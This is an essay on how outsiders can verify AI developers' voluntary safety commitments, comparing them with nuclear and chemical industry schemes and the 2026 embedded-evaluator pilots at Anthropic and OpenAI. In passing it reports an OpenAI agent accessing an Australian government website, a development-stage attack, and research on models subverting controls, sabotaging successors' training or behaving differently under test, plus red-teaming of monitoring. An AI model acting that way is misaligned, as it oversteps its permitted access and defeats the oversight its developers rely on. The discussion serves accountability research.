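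The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant, reinforces INPO's peer pressure. In 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little success. After the shutdown, it sent the utility a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the regulator had given the company a strong reason to heed it.

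The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and about one by the early 1990s. Not all of this decline is due to INPO, because the commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and utilities lose money whenever a reactor stops. INPO's inspections also miss problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, which neither INPO nor the commission had caught in time.

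Unlike the clubs that Potoski and Prakash describe, INPO keeps its grades secret, so operators can't use a good grade in advertising. The grades matter because other operators, the insurer and the regulator can act on them. Secrecy probably makes staff more candid with inspectors, but the public has to trust that someone is using the information.

The arrangement also benefited because most utilities in the 1980s were local monopolies and lost nothing by teaching each other. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling, but warned that oil companies compete and guard their technology. It also said the institute should be independent of the industry's lobbying association, but the industry set one up within that association.

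AI developers compete at least as fiercely as oil companies, but they too could suffer for each other's accidents. Suppose, using invented figures, that a disaster at any of six developers would cost each of them $50 billion, and that one developer can save $1 billion by taking a shortcut that raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That developer takes the shortcut because its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion. The other five lose an expected $2.5 billion between them, so they have a strong reason to pay for inspections. But each would prefer the others to pay, and each might want to take the same shortcut.

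### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum supports safety research and helps its members work out common practices. In 2025 it announced an agreement under which members would tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models.

When the Frontier Model Forum began, it required members to build frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and contribute to its work. It announced no inspections or penalties. These requirements exclude small companies more effectively than careless ones, so membership is weak evidence that a developer is careful about safety.

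The forum's exchange of information is probably more valuable than its brand. A developer that hears about a new way of stealing models has its own reasons to act on the warning, much as a chemical company has its own reasons to prevent explosions. The forum can therefore be useful even though membership is not a good reason to trust a company.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 asks for more. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of its single page, whose formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. It begins with the principle that each company must keep its own technology safe and earn the trust of its customers and the wider public. It then sets out four layers of controls and audits:

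1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are working.
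4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. According to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but the companies are committed to them whether or not the law requires them.

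Joining cost the signatories very little, since they already had some internal controls and an auditor's fee is trivial for companies of their size. The audit could be the most informative part of the agreement, because a company with something to hide should have more to lose from an honest one. But The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the text does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent, how audits should work or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. The text also names no agency to supervise the companies and sets no penalty for breaking the agreement. A company could therefore hire a friendly auditor, keep a bad report private and remain in the agreement.

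Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, nevertheless described the accord as if people could already rely on it as a sign of quality. He said in a post that it should give people more confidence that each laboratory's technology will work as intended (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). He was more modest when he spoke to reporters, calling the accord "a start" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

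Unlike INPO, the accord has no federal regulator behind it. Duball reports that President Trump still opposes federal legislation and told reporters that it is "very hard" for an outsider to get into such complex models. Fear of a new law can make companies behave well under a voluntary scheme, but not if they think the president will block the law.

The companies and the administration met on 3 December to set dates for parts of the accord. CNA reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and announce a process for putting the controls in place by 31 December, which is also the deadline for hiring the auditor. The companies committed to minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, and each will aim to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance. These dates make the accord easier to check, for example by seeing whether a company has an auditor in January.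 The dates do little to show whether the audit is any good, and the auditors may start work before the minimum standards exist.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, raised the same difficulty two weeks before the signing. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), she argues that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without measurement standards, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, and a rule that companies must fix what the testers find.

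### A standards authority without a regulator

Three of the signatories have discussed a more ambitious body. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an organisation that would test advanced models before release. According to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, he wanted industry to pay for it, independent experts to staff it and the government to oversee it. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers.

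Most brokerage firms that deal with the public must belong to FINRA, which can fine them or bar them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees FINRA and can overturn its decisions.

The plan for AI no longer has a government overseer. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reports that the White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the order stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first. Zuckerberg and Huang signed the accord two months after Hassabis made his proposal. Their choices fit the theory that companies will readily sign an agreement with no penalties and resist one under which they could be punished, though they may also have principled objections to regulation.

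By late September, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), the three companies hoped to launch the body without government oversight by early 2027. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its planned functions are to support outside tests before release, set rules for reporting incidents, define how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. Certifying auditors could fill one of the largest gaps in the accord. The working group had not decided whether the authority would run tests itself.

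The group had also not settled who would have to join. The authority would define which models need assessment, but the group did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round. A careful member could therefore lose business to a company that never joined. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the authority's enforcement powers were still undefined.

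Broader membership would also address the suspicion that large companies want rules that keep out small ones. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel", according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission is "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from antitrust law while lobbying for regulation. Without an exemption, competitors may hesitate to punish a rival together, because a court could treat this as an illegal boycott.

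Cohere signed a broader agreement in November, the Paris call for AI safety and security. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the signatories included ten companies, among them Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. They promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

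| Programme | Cost of joining | Who checks | Sanction | Do members share a reputation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before certification | Adopting the codes | Members themselves | Expulsion, in theory | Yes, especially after Bhopal |
| ISO 14001 | A management system and audits | An auditor the company hires | Loss of the certificate | Weakly, since members come from many industries |
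| INPO | Fees and regular inspections | INPO staff and people from other utilities | Peer pressure and higher premiums, with a regulator behind them | Yes, and they share some liability |
| Frontier Model Forum at its launch | Contributing to joint work | Nobody | None announced | Yes |
| White House Accord | Internal controls and an audit | An auditor the company hires | None | Yes |
| Proposed standards authority | Undecided | Certified auditors, and perhaps the authority | Undecided | Yes |

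The AI programmes have the shared reputation that helped INPO, but so far they lack its inspections and penalties. Expulsion would also be harder for them to use than it is for a large trade association. A chemical association with well over a hundred members can lose one without much trouble. A standards authority that expelled OpenAI would lose its influence over one of the developers it most needs to restrain, and OpenAI could keep selling its models. Expulsion would be a much stronger threat if insurers, large customers or the government refused to deal with developers outside the programme.

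Some governments may provide that threat. After an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website, Australia announced in November that it would legislate mandatory protections for all frontier AI companies operating there. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the plan includes independent evaluation, rapid incident reporting, a new regulator and "significant penalties", but the government has not yet published a bill. Anthropic and Google would have to follow the same rules as OpenAI, which gives them a reason to care how carefully OpenAI tests its agents.

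## How outsiders can see whether a promise is kept

A penalty deters a developer only if it expects someone to notice the breach. Suppose breaking a safety commitment would gain a developer $500 million, and discovery would cost it $2 billion in fines and lost business (the figures are invented). If outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering the breach, the expected loss is $400 million and the breach pays. If the chance is 30%, the expected loss is $600 million and it doesn't. In general, let $G$ be the gain, $L$ the loss on discovery and $d$ the probability of discovery. A developer that cares only about money keeps its commitment if

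$$dL > G.$$

In the example, $d$ has to exceed 25%. If the gain rises to $3 billion, no amount of inspection will deter the developer, because it would be $1 billion ahead even if discovery were certain. The economist Gary Becker analysed crime in much the same way in 1968, and his model implies that heavier penalties can make up for fewer police. With AI developers, heavier penalties can make up for less inspection only up to the largest penalty that a court will impose and the company can pay.

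Inspectors also make mistakes. If they wrongly accuse one honest developer in ten, an honest developer loses $200 million on average, and the chance of catching a real breach has to exceed 35% instead of 25%.

A breach can lead to a penalty only if an inspector looks at the right records, recognises what they mean, and tells someone who can impose one. If the chances of these steps are 50%, 80% and 60%, the overall chance is 24%, which is just too low to deter the developer in the example. Even perfect tests would not deter a developer if the inspector had no right to tell anyone.

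### When silence looks suspicious

Outsiders would need fewer inspectors if developers published the evidence themselves. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why a seller might disclose even mediocre evidence.

Suppose five developers have safety records that would be worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 to them if outsiders knew the truth. Each can publish its record or stay silent, but can't forge it. If all five stay silent, outsiders assume the average, which is 6, so the two with the best records do better by publishing. The average of the other three is 4, so the developer with a record worth 6 publishes too. The average then falls to 3, so the developer with a record worth 4 publishes, and outsiders can work out that the last one has the worst record. Economists call this process unravelling.

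Unravelling depends on developers losing little by disclosing. If publishing reduced each developer's payoff by 3.5, the best would still publish, because it would get 6.5 instead of the 6 it would get by staying silent. The second best would get 4.5 by publishing and 5 by staying silent with the other three, so the process would stop there. Outsiders could then not tell whether a silent developer had a bad record or a good one that it would lose too much by revealing.

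AI developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. A developer may also be silent because it has nothing to publish. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that companies can withhold unfavorable evidence when outsiders are unsure whether they have any. A developer that disliked a test result could therefore let people think it never ran the test, unless the law required the test.

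A developer that can't publish its evidence can still show it to inspectors whom outsiders trust, and inviting them may itself be a costly signal. Suppose, more realistically than in the earlier example, that any developer who invites inspectors loses 3 through leaked secrets, even if it is sincere. Suppose also that being believed is worth 10 and that an opportunist loses 20 if the inspectors publish a damaging report. If they have a 50% chance of finding and reporting what the opportunist is hiding, its expected loss from inviting them is $3 + 10 = 13$, which is more than the 10 it would gain, so only the sincere developer invites them. But if the developer can restrict what inspectors see and publish until that chance falls to 20%, the opportunist's expected loss is only $3 + 4 = 7$, and it will invite them too.

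The terms of an invitation therefore affect what outsiders can infer from it. A refusal is also ambiguous, because a sincere developer would keep inspectors out too if its secrets were worth 12.

### Ways of checking

In 2020 Miles Brundage and colleagues published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which started much of the current work on this problem. It argued that developers should make claims that others could check, because principles and good intentions were not enough. It recommended outside audits, payments to people who find flaws, a shared record of incidents, and hardware and software that leave reliable evidence of what a developer did.

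| Means of checking | What the checker can see | Who chooses the checker | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Whatever the company's staff look for | The company | The company |
| Outside review of a company's report | The report, and sometimes a private version and other evidence | Usually the company | Depends on the contract |
| Audit | The records, systems and staff needed to check a claim or a standard | The company, unless a regulator assigns the auditor | Depends on the contract or the law |
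| Embedded evaluation | Internal systems and decisions while the work is going on | So far, the company | The evaluator, usually subject to redaction |
| Protected reporting by staff | Whatever an employee comes across at work | Nobody, since any employee may notice a problem | The employee, or the official who receives the report |

An outside review can catch an argument that doesn't follow from its evidence, but it is less able to detect false or missing evidence. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* assessed Anthropic's case that two Claude models posed very little risk of sabotage. METR saw drafts with and without redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had less information for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic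 could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. This is only moderately reassuring, because a veto also affects which reviews are published.

An audit goes further by testing a company's claims against records and systems. Work described as an audit has often been less thorough than the term implies. METR explained in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that nobody should regard it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude. Its early work on those models was an informal pilot under a confidentiality agreement, and METR did not consider the work meaningful oversight.

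The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Brundage now runs, proposed four assurance levels in January 2026 so that people could tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. The lowest is an audit of particular systems over a limited time. The highest is continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The levels describe how confident an auditor can be, not how safe the company is, so a thorough audit could establish with great confidence that a developer is careless.

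Employees can notice things that an auditor would not think to ask about. Suppose the evidence of a skipped test is in one of 1,000 files. An auditor who reads 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding it. If an employee narrows the search to 100 files, the chance rises to 50%. The auditor can then confirm the problem from documents without relying on the employee's word. Employees will only help if they feel safe enough to talk, and the dismissals at OpenAI may have made some less willing.

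### Why evaluators want to be inside

Outsiders have mostly tested finished AI models. OpenAI has supported independent tests of models before release since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged assessments of risks including deception, cyberattacks and work in biological laboratories. These tests can reveal dangerous capabilities, but outsiders can learn little from them about what happened during the previous six months.

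Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final version isn't enough. A model may do harm inside the company long before release, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. The risk may depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. And a model may behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues that the Hugging Face attack arose too early in development for a final test to catch it.

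Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer, with access to its internal systems and staff. Apollo has an interest in arguing for them, since it hoped to become one. Its argument is still persuasive for promises about a company's conduct, because someone who only tests the released model cannot tell whether the company paused training when it said it did.

### The September pledges

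On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in an essay calling for a slower pace of AI development. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, quotes him as saying that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A few days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

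These pledges were nearly cheap talk, because neither company faced a penalty for breaking them. But they gave critics specific wording to compare with the eventual contracts.

Evaluators quickly set out what they thought the words should mean. More than 100 people had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) when it appeared on 18 September, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It asks for:

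- evaluators with full editorial control, no significant commercial business with the developer and no payment that depends on what they find
- several evaluating organisations with different expertise, which may say where they disagree
- publication of methods, access and findings, with redactions only for a limited time and to protect critical interests such as security and privacy
- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding
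- the same access as a developer's highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff

Several signatories work for organisations that stand to gain access or funding from such a scheme. But the conditions would also restrict the evaluators, and the first one would exclude some of the companies most eager for the work.

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator on the same day. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt Claude under a partnership announced in 2025, so it may not meet the forum's condition on commercial ties.

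Anthropic admitted that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way of funding them. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company will pay Accenture even though it says pooled or government funding would be better.

### Anthropic's terms with METR

The Indian Express reported that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published, although Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work, and another was to bar evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions,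 and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

The fear of leaks has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the six evaluators have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can question a redaction publicly without revealing what it covers.

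NDTV also describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing:

1. Evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge.
3. Evaluators have employee-like access and similar publication rights to those in the second tier.

Only METR was in the third tier. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, was in the first tier and reviewed the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish without editorial control, so SecureBio's terms fall short of his pledge. Anthropic says it uses the first tier because new evaluators need time to learn how its models work and to establish a working relationship. This is reasonable for a first review, but a company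 could also use the lowest tier to keep a critical evaluator on probation.

Mikita Balesni had sought an agreement against designs that hide a model's reasoning. If developers adopted it but withheld their models' architecture, evaluators might be unable to confirm that the developers were keeping it.

Security specialists disagree about how much the arrangement can achieve. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls it the kind of oversight people have been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared its evaluators to bank examiners, and Krell replies that large banks get teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects the METR team to spend most of its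 time keeping up with documents. Both men can be right, because six people can discover a great deal and still be unable to certify that nothing is wrong.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. Its four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said it would give them "deep access" to internal models and systems.

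The table compares these agreements with METR's work at Anthropic. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from partway through training.

| Evaluator | People and time | Access | Contact with employees | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessors, except customer data, privileged information and architecture | Anthropic says embedded evaluators can speak directly to employees | No veto over findings. METR can publicly question narrow redactions |
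| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Pre-approved staff. Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents | Interviews are not among the published terms | Transluce controls its report. OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
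| METR at OpenAI | The first phase covers one large training run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Discussions with relevant staff if the assessment needs them | Publication after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of interpretability researchers | Internal models and systems | Discussions with relevant staff if the assessment needs them | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

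The assessments themselves look worthwhile. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) aims to find out whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains models by rewarding successful actions. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable investigations.

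Mowshowitz is less impressed by Goodfire's role. OpenAI says the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, which he thinks sounds like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may receive such an offer again, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, though its refusal suggests that it values its independence.

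Contact with employees is one of the weakest parts of the programme. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. This could deter employees from reporting problems in confidence. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

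Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a manager cut a test short, and the records are unclear. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined and how this limits the report. Readers then get some of the benefit of unravelling, because they know that OpenAI didn't confirm something. But they still won't know whether OpenAI was hiding a shortened test or thought the engineer was mistaken.

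Transluce's terms are the most fully explained. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it will accept no payment, although OpenAI will cover computing costs. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will report what OpenAI granted and refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives or to the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation.

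The committee will also receive Transluce's full report, including the results on internal-only models. Nuclear operators handle their inspection grades similarly, keeping them secret except from people who can act on them. The committee can hold back a model, so a private finding could still have consequences, but the public would have to trust the committee to use that power.

### Is this employee-like access?

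Several critics said OpenAI's terms fell short of Altman's promise, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI controls much of what the assessors can investigate and gives each of them different terms. It points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR proposed. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI itself published the footnote.

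Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, called Altman's wording "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He may resent the company, but he knows better than most people what access an OpenAI employee has.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and obtain official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was providing deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, including those that matter most for assessing safety claims.

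The critics are right about the access, but it is a little harder to say that Altman broke his promise, because he set no deadline and the current agreements are pilots. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. Mowshowitz hopes the pilots will lead to what Altman promised, but he is worried because OpenAI's announcement mentioned its commitments under the White House Accord and not Altman's much stronger pledge.

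It is also unclear how much the programme reveals about OpenAI's sincerity. Mowshowitz says nobody was forcing the company to do it, whereas ITPro thinks political pressure forced it to. The accord is voluntary and specifies so little about auditors that OpenAI could probably have satisfied it with less. But California sued the company on the day of the announcement, and a developer being sued has reasons to invite assessors even if it is insincere.

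### What evaluators have published so far

The best evidence about outside access is what evaluators have been able to find and say. Before the pledges, METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices. According to The Indian Express, they planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. A company that wanted to hide something might have been less accommodating, but the investigators would have missed those transcripts if they had left after two days.

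OpenAI redacted non-public information from the investigators' report, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis and tone after the company commented on it. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually had. But they also said that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected their drafting and redaction decisions. Evaluators who take no money from a developer may still soften a report because they want to be invited back.

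METR has also tested the systems that companies use to detect misbehaviour by their own AI agents. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring in early 2026, and a similar exercise at OpenAI, with a Redwood employee, appeared in October. METR reports that both exercises revealed previously unknown weaknesses. Such tests help outsiders check a promise to monitor models, because a company can sincerely believe its monitoring works when it doesn't.

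The most extensive findings appeared on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, where it had data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that number.

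Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's equivalent estimate was 1.9 times because it included newer models that the public could not test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that employees using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these informal answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's progress.

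Readers can't check most of this for themselves. METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Infobae reports that METR admitted the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what was driving the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster, and that the information was commercially sensitive. Unravelling fails in cases like this because an honest company might withhold the same evidence as a company hiding how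 it was cutting corners.

McCandlish also said the study was separate from the embedded evaluator programme and began well before it. The programme's terms may allow more disclosure. Boero (2026) says in the title of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company won't be able to silence METR. That may be true of METR's conclusions, but the November report shows that a company can leave a conclusion unchanged while removing the reasons to believe it.

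Anthropic's permission to publish this particular finding is also not strong evidence of its openness. Faster progress may worry people who study AI risk, but it could attract investors, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

A second METR document from the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is better evidence because in it METR disagrees with Anthropic on a point that is awkward for the company. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Although Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

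Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading its study and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's frontier safety framework. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her as saying that the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already. This was her own interpretation, but it illustrates what high access can add to an if-then commitment, since without the internal data nobody outside Anthropic could have argued about whether the condition had been met.

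Public disagreement can also improve a company's own reports. After reviewing another Anthropic risk report in the spring, METR (2026) published its original review, an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, and a list of the differences between the two reviews.

### Who pays the evaluator, and who picks it

Expert evaluators are of little use if they are afraid to report what they find. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues found that auditors chosen and paid by the factories often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In an experiment they published in 2013, some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. These auditors were paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. They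 were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment alone achieved. It does support Anthropic's view that pooled funding would be better than paying an evaluator directly. Anthropic said in its October statement that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, but Anthropic and OpenAI both still choose their own evaluators.

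METR has solved part of this problem. It states in *Featured Research* that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although companies have provided access and free use of their models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so losing one company's goodwill would not bankrupt it. Losing access would still prevent it from doing much of its work. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

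A developer that chooses its evaluators honestly can also end up with ones who share its assumptions, because the people qualified to assess frontier models often come from the same small research community as the people who build them. Using several organisations, as the evaluators' letter proposes, helps if those organisations disagree with each other. Having a regulator or a common fund assign the evaluators would help more.

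### Small teams and weak tests

Even an independent evaluator may overlook a breach because there is too much to read. Mother Jones reports that METR and Redwood had to leave much of their analysis of the Hugging Face attack to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, missing key details or very hard to understand. Hiring more people would help, and so would letting the developer's employees point evaluators to the right files.

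The tests may be inadequate as well. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned in November that the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research were also getting harder to measure. A developer could run every test it promised, let an evaluator watch, and still miss a danger because the tests were too easy. It could also miss a danger if the model behaves well only when it recognises a test.

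How much a clean report should reassure outsiders depends on how likely the evaluation was to detect a breach. Suppose outsiders think there is a 20% chance that a developer has broken a promise. If the evaluation would detect a breach 24% of the time and never accuses an honest developer, a clean report lowers their estimate only to 16%. If it would detect a breach 90% of the time, the estimate falls to about 2%. A company can quote either report in the same way in a press release, so evaluators need to explain what they could have missed.

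### Promises that nobody could check

Access can't make up for vague wording, as the dispute over Altman's pledge shows. "Employee-like" could describe a new recruit's access or a senior researcher's. His supporters can say that OpenAI's assessors see some of the same material as employees, and his critics can reply that the assessors can't talk freely to colleagues or read Slack. Evaluators also can't verify an "early warning threshold" with much confidence unless the company has specified how to measure it and what to do when the measurements conflict.

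Some of this vagueness was unavoidable, because nobody knew in September how embedded evaluation would work. But many terms could have been precise from the start, including the number of evaluators, which systems they could access, when they would start and who could block a report. If Altman had promised to give evaluators access to OpenAI's internal Slack by 1 December, anyone could have checked by asking one of them.

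## What AI developers did when commitments became expensive

The broadest attempt to check AI developers' promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scores all sixteen companies that signed the 2023 White House pledges. It breaks the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point for each indicator it met, according to documents it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores before the team discussed the rest.

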